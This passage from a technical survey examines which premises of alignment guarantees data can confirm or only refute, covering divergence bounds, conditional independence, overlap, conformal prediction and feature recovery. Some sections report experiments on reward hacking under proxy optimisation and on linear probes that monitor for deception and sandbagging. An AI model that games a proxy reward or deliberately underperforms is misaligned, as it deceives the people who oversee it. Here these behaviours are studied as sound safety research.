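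Often a sample can bound a property from one side but not the other. In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988), Donoho considers the number of peaks in a distribution. Any distribution might have extra peaks too small for a sample to reveal, so no one can establish that it has at most three. But if the data form three pronounced clusters, we may be able to say with 95 percent confidence that the distribution has at least three peaks. To get this bound, Donoho takes all the distributions close enough to the sample to be plausible and finds the smallest number of peaks among them. This works because a small change to a distribution can add many peaks but can't remove a large one.

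Similarly, if the training probabilities are known, a sample can put a lower bound on the largest density ratio C but not an upper bound. If coded requests made up 1 in 1,000 training requests and a developer finds 20 among 1,000 user requests, then with 95 percent confidence they make up at least 1.3 percent of requests in use, so C is at least 13. This refutes the premise that C is at most 10, but no sample could establish that C is at most 20. For margins, a sample can give only an upper bound, because each further pair of a harmful and a harmless request can lower the smallest distance but never raise it.

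### How large a divergence can samples certify?

If the developer knows the training distribution q only from samples, lower bounds have a ceiling as well. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove this for the KL divergence from p to q, even when p is fully known. They mix a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) × q + (1/N) × p

The mixture q̃ draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Every outcome therefore has at least 1/N as much probability under q̃ as under p, so the density ratio p/q̃ is at most N and the KL divergence from p to q̃ is at most ln N. But with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 1/4 for N of 2 or more, all N draws from q̃ come from q and can't be distinguished from a sample of q alone.

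Any formula that turns a sample into a lower bound on the divergence, and is right at least 99 percent of the time for every q, gives a bound above ln N on at most 1 percent of samples from q̃. At least a quarter of samples from q̃ are indistinguishable from samples from q, so the formula gives a bound above ln N on at most 4 percent of samples from q, however large the true divergence is.

A billion samples can therefore certify about 21 nats, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural. Certifying 100 nats would take about 3 × 10⁴³ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for a developer who has only samples from both distributions.

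The ceiling disappears if q is a language model whose probabilities the developer can compute. For any rival model B,

KL(data‖A) ≥ average over the data of ln(B's probability / A's probability)

If real texts are typically e⁵⁰ times more likely under model B than under model A, then A's divergence from the data is about 50 nats or more. Comparing A with a better model can therefore prove that A fits badly, but failing to find a better model doesn't prove that A fits well.

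Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, such as a sentence about its translation. It equals the KL divergence from the distribution of real pairs to the distribution of randomly matched pairs. McAllester and Stratos prove a somewhat looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 for a formula that uses only a sample of N real pairs, or about 46 nats for a billion pairs. No such formula could therefore certify, from a billion pairs, a premise that a model's activations retain 100 nats of information about its input.

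An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos generated pairs with a mutual information of 106 nats and trained several estimators on batches of 128. A popular method that maximises a lower bound stopped at 4.85, which is ln 128. Their own estimator, which subtracts one estimated entropy (a measure of unpredictability) from another, gave 104. But its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true value. On randomly matched news articles it returned −2.4 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

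A sample is enough to bound entropy from above, because a model's log loss can be estimated from the sample and is never less than the entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that any lower bound certified from a sample has a ceiling of the same order as the one for mutual information. This limits what developers can certify about pretrained models, because the KL divergence from the data to a model is the log loss minus the entropy. If the log loss is 100 nats per text and the sample is a billion texts, the developer can certify at most about 46 nats of entropy, so a divergence of 54 nats remains possible. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no superintelligent model could predict the data better than that bound allows, and that it is not surprising that such proofs are infeasible.

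### Conditional independence

Several premises in alignment proofs require two quantities to be independent. A developer who can observe both can test this by shuffling one of them many times and checking whether the association is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. This test can refute independence, but it can't rule out a very weak association.

The problem is much harder if the premise controls for a third quantity. For example, a developer might want to know whether a grader's score depends on a response's length after controlling for its quality, measured on a continuous scale. Score and length are conditionally independent if, among responses of exactly the same quality, knowing the length doesn't help predict the score. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no useful test for this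 exists. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects dependence at most 5 percent of the time for every dependent distribution, whatever the sample size. This is true even if all three quantities have known limits.

A hidden code can make conditional independence true without detectably changing the data. Suppose the score depends on length even when quality is held fixed. We can change the quality figures from the twentieth decimal place onwards so that those digits encode the length, with a vast number of codewords for each length. The exact quality now determines the length, so the score is independent of length given quality. But a sample will almost never contain the same codeword twice, and the digits look random to anyone without the code, so the altered data are indistinguishable from the original.

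Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are well separated from every conditionally independent one, so the dependence is more than the addition of a rare component. For each conditionally independent distribution, there is some event whose probability differs by about 4 percentage points or more. Someone who knew the code could therefore tell the two apart, but no test works when the code is unknown.

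*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a test can do better than guessing exactly when there is a positive minimum total variation distance between two sets. The first contains all mixtures of the distributions that satisfy the premise, along with the limits of those mixtures, and the second contains all mixtures of the distributions that violate it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The smallest achievable sum of the test's two error rates is 1 minus the minimum distance between the sets.

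In one example, a machine either repeats one unknown number between 0 and 1 or draws a new number each time. After one observation, no test can do better than guessing, because if the repeated number was chosen at random, the first output has the same distribution for both kinds of machine. Two observations are enough to tell the machines apart. With the hidden code, however, no finite sample is enough, because the code can always have more codewords than the sample can exhaust.

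The rule also shows how knowing a reward's limits helps. Suppose a reward lies between 0 and 1, and its average is either at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. A test that observes one reward and answers "at least 0.8" with probability equal to that reward is wrong at most 20 percent of the time in either case. Larsson and colleagues show that no test based on a single observation has a smaller sum of the two maximum error rates.

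Shah and Peters note that their theorem also applies to testing whether two conditional distributions are equal. Many guarantees about new inputs depend on this equality. The calculation that multiplied a filter's error rate by C allowed the mix of requests to change between training and use, but assumed that a given request is equally likely to be harmful in both. If requests are represented by continuous activations, a developer can't test this assumption without making others.

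Some additional knowledge makes conditional independence testable. If quality takes only a few values, such as grades from 1 to 5, the developer can test independence within each grade. The developer can also test it if they know the distribution of score or length given quality. Otherwise, Shah and Peters suggest predicting score from quality and length from quality, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. For large samples, this test has the right false alarm rate if the predictions approach the true conditional averages quickly enough. The product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, so with 10,000 responses it should be well below 0.0001. This assumption is milder, but the developer still can't verify it from the data alone.

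### Overlap in high dimensions

Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients face a version of the coverage problem. They usually assume strict overlap, which means that the probability of treatment, given a patient's recorded characteristics, was between η and 1 − η. If the groups are the same size and η = 0.1, the density ratio between them must lie between 1/9 and 9.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how demanding this is when there are many characteristics. The limits on the density ratio also limit the chi-squared divergence, to

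1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ≈ 7.1

and this figure doesn't grow with the number of characteristics. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as in the proof about correlated proxies, the distance between the two groups' averages is at most √7.1 ≈ 2.7 if the characteristics are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. Spread over p characteristics, the average difference is at most 2.7/√p. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 characteristics and 0.027 for 10,000.

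For text, the two groups could be training requests and user requests, with each token counted as a characteristic. With η = 0.1, strict overlap limits the KL divergence between the groups to 1.76 nats for the whole text. For requests of 1,000 tokens, the average per token must therefore be below 0.002 nats. A slight but consistent difference in style would violate strict overlap.

A developer can use this to refute the premise. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 new requests, its true accuracy is above 93 percent with 95 percent confidence, which rules out η = 0.1. In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) develop one-sided tests of this kind, which assume only that observations are independent draws from one distribution.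 They warn that the common practice of inspecting estimated treatment probabilities can mislead.

A classifier that fails to separate the groups doesn't confirm overlap. A better classifier might succeed, or the groups might differ in only one request in a million. *Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) offers a test whose rejection indicates that overlap problems are absent or very mild. The test uses only the few most extreme treatment probabilities. The two-distribution argument implies that its conclusion must rest on some assumption about how these probabilities behave beyond the observed range.

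Leaving out the cases without overlap can mean discarding most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a researcher can keep at most a share (1 − accuracy)/η of the cases. If a classifier is right 99 percent of the time and η is 0.1, the researcher must discard at least 90 percent of the data, and the conclusions then apply only to the remaining cases.

High dimension is not a problem if the groups differ in only a few respects. In the first example of coverage, C stayed at 20 however long the requests were, because only the share of coded requests changed. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a summary of the characteristics is enough if the summary captures everything that distinguishes the groups. The bound on averages is also much weaker if a few underlying factors drive most of the characteristics. A developer who relies on either of these assumptions about structure has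 to defend it separately.

### When the obstacle is computation

The limits on samples apply even to a developer with unlimited computing power. Such a developer could still determine whether a dictionary satisfies RIP, because the dictionary is fully known.

The first NP-hardness proofs for RIP are narrow. Bandeira and Dobriban choose a δ so close to 1 that the question becomes whether some small set of directions is exactly linearly dependent. This leaves open whether RIP is easier to certify at a more useful value, such as δ = 0.4. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* proves that, for every δ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish dictionaries that satisfy RIP from those that fail even a version weakened by certain constant factors. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a dictionary. In the puzzle, exactly one of up to three variables in each clause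 must be true. If the puzzle has a solution, some small set of directions violates the weaker version of RIP. If every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of clauses unsatisfied, the dictionary satisfies RIP. Both proofs assume only P ≠ NP.

Natarajan and Wu (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, reach a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. They show that it is hard even to distinguish dictionaries with a tiny δ from those whose δ is near 1 for far smaller sets. They assume the small-set expansion hypothesis, according to which it is NP-hard to tell whether a network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest.

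All of these proofs concern the worst case, and a dictionary built from a logic puzzle may have little in common with one that training produces. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) considers random dictionaries instead. It requires a certifier never to accept a dictionary that lacks RIP and, for large sizes, to accept at least two thirds of the random ones. It proves that no fast certifier can do both, under the planted dense subgraph assumption that no fast algorithm can detect an unusually dense cluster hidden in a random network. The result applies only when δ shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

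*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction on δ. Its evidence is that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, a broad class, fail. A random dictionary of N directions in M dimensions very probably satisfies RIP for sets of up to about δ²M/log N directions, but certifying this appears to become computationally hard for sets well above √M. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, M/log N is 237 and √M is 48, though these numbers only indicate the scale because the theorems don't fix the constants. A developer who draws the dictionary at random can rely on the high probability that RIP holds, but an SAE learns its dictionary from data.

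The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). None of these results on RIP assumed the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open. The refutation does not contradict the small-set expansion hypothesis or the planted dense subgraph assumption, both still unproved, because a faster 3-SAT algorithm that still takes more than polynomial time is compatible with them.

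After the refutation, NP-hardness is weaker evidence about running times. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and a developer can no longer cite the refuted hypothesis to argue that certification must take exponential time. In practice the difference may be small. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be far faster than an exponential one, but it would still need about 3 × 10³⁸ steps for n = 16,384 directions. The refutation doesn't affect the theorems about samples, which assume nothing about computation.

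### Four kinds of premise

If data can bound a quantity on only one side, a developer may be able to refute a premise about it but not confirm it. For example, if a guarantee requires C to be at most 20, a lower bound on C above 20 would refute that premise, but no lower bound could confirm it. Confirming it would require an upper bound of 20 or less.

| Kind | What a sample can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
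| Estimable | Limit the quantity from both sides, ever more tightly | Failure rate on requests like those in the sample; average of a score with known limits |
| Boundable from one side | Confirm the premise if a loose bound is good enough | Entropy of text is at most 100 nats, shown by the log loss |
| Refutable only | Show that the premise is false, but never that it is true | Largest density ratio is at most 20; smallest margin is at least r; two observed quantities are independent |
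| Neither | Provide no distribution-free evidence either way | Conditional independence given a continuous quantity; average or correlation of rewards without limits |

The correlation r between proxy and true reward belongs in the last row even if experts can observe the true reward. A catastrophe too rare to appear in a sample can greatly lower r, and other rare responses can raise it. For example, if r is 0.8, adding one response in a million whose proxy and true rewards are both 10,000 standard deviations above average raises it to 0.998. Light tails belong there too, because adding a rare component can make any tail heavy, and cutting off a heavy tail beyond the observed range makes it light.

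RIP fits the table if computing time replaces data as the limit on what a developer can check. Each set of directions that a developer checks gives a lower bound on δ. Coherence gives an upper bound, but it is useful only for very small sets. For sets of 50 or 100 directions, a developer can in practice refute RIP but not confirm it.

A premise can move to a better row if the developer accepts a weaker version of it. No sample can show that every density ratio is below 100, but if the developer can compute the ratios, as in distillation, a sample can show that larger ones are rare. The guarantee then has to allow for those exceptions. This is acceptable if a failure loses at most 1 point, but it makes the guarantee useless if a failure loses a billion. Some algorithms avoid the problem by testing only the consequence their proof uses, instead of the premise itself.

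## Experiments in which the premise is known by construction

Even when no sample can confirm a premise, researchers can study what happens if it is false. They create the data or the true reward themselves, so they know whether the premise holds, and then compare the outcome with the guaranteed one.

### Optimising a proxy when the true reward is on record

Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of their five tasks a true reward that played no part in training on the proxy:

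- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- **Glucose:** A program gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Pandemic:** A program sets lockdown restrictions, and the proxy omits their political cost.
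- **Garden:** The tomato-watering robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.
- **Chatbot:** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

Most of the base policies imitated sensible behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. Under all five, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward, as the r-correlation theorem requires. Optimising the proxy without a penalty still gave a much lower true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, for example, a car stopped on the ramp for good, which kept highway traffic moving fast but blocked the cars behind it.

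The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
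| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

With the best penalty, the policy beat the base policy in every task. It achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 16 percent in the pandemic task.

In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on action probabilities alone, the best result was −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy.

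The chatbot row has no last entry because the larger reward model is also a proxy, though a better one than the small model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o mini compare the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained chatbot won 52.8 percent of comparisons in the median run and at least 52 percent in all five. With the usual KL penalty, the median was 51.5 percent, but one run won only 11.9 percent.

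All these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer would not know which strength that was. For the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths of the penalty in the table. Three gave a better true reward than the base policy and four gave a worse one. The strongest penalty gave a true reward of −113.3 thousand. At that strength, λ equals one standard deviation of the proxy reward, which is enough under the theorem for any positive r. The theorem would have ruled out this result if training had maximised the penalised reward exactly, so the problem was probably in the optimisation or the estimate of the divergence.

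For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at five of nine strengths, and the KL penalty at two of them. A developer who has to guess the strength is therefore more likely to improve on the base policy with the chi-squared penalty, but could still end up with a worse chatbot.

### Coverage and KL divergence on a graph task

Chen and colleagues could calculate coverage for a graph-reasoning task because they knew the distribution that produced the data. At many points during training, they recorded the model's KL divergence, its coverage profile and its Pass@N, the share of problems it solves in at least one of N attempts.

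The KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N. The coverage profile was the better predictor for large N, where the KL divergence could predict changes in Pass@N in the wrong direction.

An example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose every problem has one correct answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1/8 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of nearly 1 on 90 percent of the problems and one in a million on the rest. The KL divergence is 2.1 for A and 1.4 for B, so B looks better. With a single attempt, B solves 90 percent of the problems and A solves 12.5 percent. With 18 attempts A is ahead, and with 100 it solves nearly every problem while B is still at 90 percent.

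The checkpoints that won Chen and colleagues' tournament also had better Pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues varied response length. At the end of training, the KL divergence was larger for longer responses, in proportion to their length, but the coverage profile was about the same at every length. The bound that derives coverage from KL divergence was therefore far too pessimistic for long responses. All of this evidence comes from one kind of synthetic task, and ordinary text may behave differently.

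### Sparse autoencoders with too few units

The theorems about recovering features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume a limit on how often features occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied correlated features in SAEs with fewer units than there are features. A unit is one entry of the SAE's code and its direction in the dictionary.

One experiment trained an SAE with a single unit on activations generated from two features with perpendicular directions. The first feature was active in a quarter of the inputs. Ideally, the unit would learn the first feature and ignore the second.

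| Relation between the features | Second feature active when the first is active / inactive | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | The first feature |
| Second occurs only with the first | 20% / 0% | The first plus about a quarter of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | A mixture if the sparsity penalty was weak, the first feature if it was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | The first minus part of the second |

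Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging, and trace it to the reconstruction error that training minimises. Take the second row, and let the features be "animal" and "dog". "Animal" occurs alone in 20 percent of texts and together with "dog" in 5 percent. If the unit's direction is tilted by an angle θ from "animal" towards "dog", the average squared error is

0.20 × sin²θ + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2θ)

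With no tilt, the unit reconstructs "animal" perfectly and misses "dog" completely, so the error is 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the tilt is about 13 degrees. The direction is then (0.97, 0.23), so the "dog" part is about a quarter the size of the "animal" part, as in the experiment. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because "dog" never occurs without "animal" and so never makes the unit active more often.

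When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two units, it learned the true features whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even though correlation violates the independence premise of Cui and colleagues' recovery theorem. But if one feature occurs only with the other, a second unit causes a different error, called absorption. For example, a unit for American cities may fail to respond to New York because New York has its own unit.

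Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the test must be indirect. If an SAE's existing units contain parts of features that it has no room for, they should lose those parts when units are added. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 units, and continued training both the original and the extended SAEs. They then compared how far the old directions had moved along the new ones with how far they had moved along 64 random directions.

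The score was highest for SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but was still above zero at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. In one case, a single added unit came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that changed most in the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files. This fits the explanation, but the test can't establish that the new units are true features, or how many units an SAE would need to avoid hedging.

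Chanin and colleagues also tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out by using a nested SAE, in which a small group of units must also reconstruct the activations by itself. The small group tends to hedge, while the full SAE tends to absorb. In a toy example with four known features, giving the small group's error a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features. For Gemma, they had to choose the weights by benchmark scores. Scores on several benchmarks were best when each group had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, but scores on another were better with higher values, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the disagreement.

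### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a set of possible answers with a promised hit rate, the share of questions for which the set contains the correct answer. The developer sets a threshold the same way as for Zhang and colleagues' conversation filter.

If the target is 90 percent and there are 99 questions with known answers, the threshold is the highest value for which the model gives the correct answer at least that probability on 90 or more of the questions. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least the threshold.

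If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, and all 100 are ranked from highest to lowest by the probability assigned to the correct answer, the new question is equally likely to take any place. It reaches the threshold if it ranks in the top 90, so the hit rate is at least 90 percent.

#### New subjects

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) broke exchangeability by setting the threshold on one exam subject and testing it on another. They tried all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with 16 open models. Every model had pairs with a hit rate well below 90 percent, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

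If the density ratio of each question were known, the developer could restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration questions that are more likely to appear in the new subject than in the original one. This assumes that a given question has the same answers in both subjects. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate these ratios from raw text, so they summarised each question in 384 numbers, trained a classifier on those numbers to tell the two subjects apart, and derived approximate ratios from its output.

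The median hit rate rose for every model, and the sets grew only modestly. For some pairs, the hit rate was still below 90 percent. The accompanying theorem guarantees 90 percent minus a term that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects. Measuring this term would require the answers to the new questions, so part of the premise remains unchecked.

#### The same questions under social pressure

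Reweighting the questions can't help when something other than the questions changes. In Hu and Su's *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), four open models answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again after reading an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Hu and Su set the threshold using the answers given alone. The hit rate was 90.0 percent when the models answered alone and 73.9 percent after the conversation. It was about 94 percent when the other models disagreed or all gave the correct answer.

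The test questions came from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so every density ratio between them was 1. Checking coverage of the questions would have found nothing wrong. But the probability the models assigned to the correct answer changed, even for the same question.

The effect differed widely between models. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma's hit rate stayed at 90 percent while Qwen's fell to 61 percent. When answering alone, both models gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.75, so their confidence did not predict this difference. In the conversation, that probability dropped by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen.

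A developer can test for this before deployment. Hu and Su found that how often a model changed its answer under pressure predicted its hit rate under pressure much better than its accuracy or its confidence alone. Setting the threshold using answers given under pressure brought the hit rate back to 90 percent, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options when they treated the four models as one system. This remedy only works if the developer knows which kind of pressure to expect.

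#### The same questions with new settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the settings used to run the model. They varied the temperature, which controls how extreme the model's probabilities are, and quantization, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory.

Lowering the temperature can push a correct answer out of the set without changing how the answers are ranked. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct answer and 0.5 and 0.25 to two wrong ones. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The correct answer's probability falls to 0.17, which is below the threshold.

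Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with 12 combinations of settings. The table gives average hit rates for models running with 4-bit parameters and a temperature of 0.5, when the developer sets the threshold with either the same settings or different ones. The target is 90 percent.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
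| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the averages stayed within a few points of the target. The effect varied between models, and some mismatches raised the hit rate above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicted the size of the loss.

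Here the developer largely controls whether the premise holds. The developer can keep the settings fixed, or calibrate with each possible combination of settings and use the most lenient threshold. The second option restored the target in nearly every case but produced larger sets. It works because the developer can list the settings in advance, which isn't possible for everything that other models or users might write.

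### Deception probes outside their training data

A linear probe for deception has no guaranteed detection rate, but using it as a monitor relies on a similar premise, that what separates deceptive from honest responses in the training data also separates them elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this premise with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-played deception and evaluated it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

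The chance that a random deceptive response scored above a random honest one was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the deception, as in Schwarz's experiment with matched pairs of requests, but training on the role-play data had found a direction that didn't carry over to the test datasets.

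Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better direction within the role-play data. They split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer well. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test datasets, and it reached 0.832 on sandbagging. But the search chose the directions by their performance on labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and a developer wouldn't have such examples for a kind that nobody has seen.

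They also tried a selection method that doesn't need such examples. A language model read the role-play responses at the two ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast between them was likely to apply elsewhere. Using only the 19 best-rated directions raised the harder insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662. The method is promising, but it was tested on only one model with one training dataset, and it helped least where the original probe was weakest.

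### How often the premise fails in use

None of these experiments measures how often a premise fails in deployed systems, because the researchers decided when it would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training in their simulated control tasks so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. This made the tasks suitable for testing a remedy, but a developer can't infer how common hacking is elsewhere from its occurrence in all of them. Lin and colleagues counted every pair of subjects equally, whereas real users may rarely move from one subject to a very different one.

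The missing frequency can matter more than the measured effect. In Hu and Su's experiment, unanimous wrong answers lowered the hit rate by 16.1 percentage points. Suppose a deployed system encounters them on a share s of its questions and otherwise answers alone. Its hit rate is then

90 − 16.1 × s

That is 89.8 percent if s is 1 percent, and about 82 percent if s is 50 percent. To estimate s, a developer would need records of real conversations and a way to know which of the other models' answers were wrong. The 16.1-point effect might also differ, because real conversations won't follow Hu and Su's script.

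## Attempts to measure separation and expansion in real data

Researchers can choose whether a premise holds when they generate the data, but they have to measure whether it holds for real photographs or film reviews. Most of these measurements err in a known direction, which determines whether they can support a premise or only refute it.

### Distances between image classes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. By 2020, several researchers had argued that classifiers can resist such changes only by becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* disputed this by combining its theorem about r-separated data with measurements of four image datasets.

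The proof constructs the classifier. It assigns an image x to the class that contains the nearest possible image:

predicted class = the class i for which dist(x, class i) is smallest

A photograph of a cat is at distance zero from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, the image is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

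The researchers defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Typical attack size | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
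| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In the first three datasets, the distance between classes is 3 to 7 times the size of a typical attack, and in Restricted ImageNet it is 36 times. The theorem's guarantee covers only changes of up to half that distance, so in SVHN it covers changes up to 1.5 times the size of a typical attack.

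These figures leave out a few images. SVHN contains an image that appears twice with different labels, so the smallest distance between differently labeled images in the full dataset is zero. Taken literally, the premise is false for SVHN, although it may hold for nearly all of its images. The researchers set aside three of its 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

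Even after such exclusions, the distance measured on a sample, like any margin, can be larger than the true one but never smaller. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.1 billion pairs with different labels. If one such pair in a trillion were closer than 0.06, a training set of this size would have about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. By the two-distribution argument, no sample, however large, could rule out closer pairs.

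A sample can confirm a weaker statement, that images of different classes rarely lie close together. None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 is closer than 0.22 to a training image of another class, so with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images from the same source would be closer than that. The paper similarly concedes that images of different classes may lie close together, but too rarely to appear in the test set.

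The theorem also doesn't help a developer find the classifier, which needs the distance to every possible cat. A developer who uses the training images instead gets the nearest-neighbour rule, and separation doesn't make this rule accurate. Separation ensures that a new cat is far from all dogs, but not that a training cat is nearby. Suppose the classes are 0.2 apart, and a new cat is 0.5 from the nearest training cat and 0.3 from the nearest training dog. The rule then labels the new cat a dog.

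Training neural networks did not produce the classifier either. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 94 percent of test images correctly, but none of them under attack. The most robust network in the paper classified 85 percent correctly, and 52 percent under attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced a network that withstood attacks on 93 percent of the training images but only 44 percent of the test images. These figures are from 2020, and the gap may have narrowed since. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* later constructed a case in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

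### Does geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The classifier in the separation theorem makes no mistakes. Other theorems start from the mistakes that real classifiers do make. If a classifier is wrong on a region E of the possible images, an attacker who can change an image by ε succeeds on every image within ε of E. Let h be the smallest probability that such an enlarged region can have:

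h(α, ε) = minimum of P(E and everything within ε of it), over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α

A classifier with error rate α fails under attack on at least a fraction h(α, ε) of images. The data are concentrated if h is close to 1 even when α and ε are small.

If data follow a standard bell curve in each of 10,000 independent directions, a typical point is about 100 from the centre. Yet at least 99 percent of points lie within 4.7 of any region that has a probability of 1 percent. Because the data are this concentrated, an attacker can make any classifier with a 1 percent error rate fail on almost every input, using changes smaller than 5 percent of a typical input's length.

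In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate h from a sample and applied it to images. Since nobody can search all regions, they considered only regions made up of everything outside a set of boxes. Their algorithm finds the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, leaving everything outside the boxes as the error region. This is meant to keep errors away from dense clusters, because a region that touches one would cover it after only a small enlargement.

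They compared the regions they found with networks trained to resist attack. Attack sizes refer to the largest change in any pixel.

| Dataset and attack size | Region found | Region after enlargement | Network's error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

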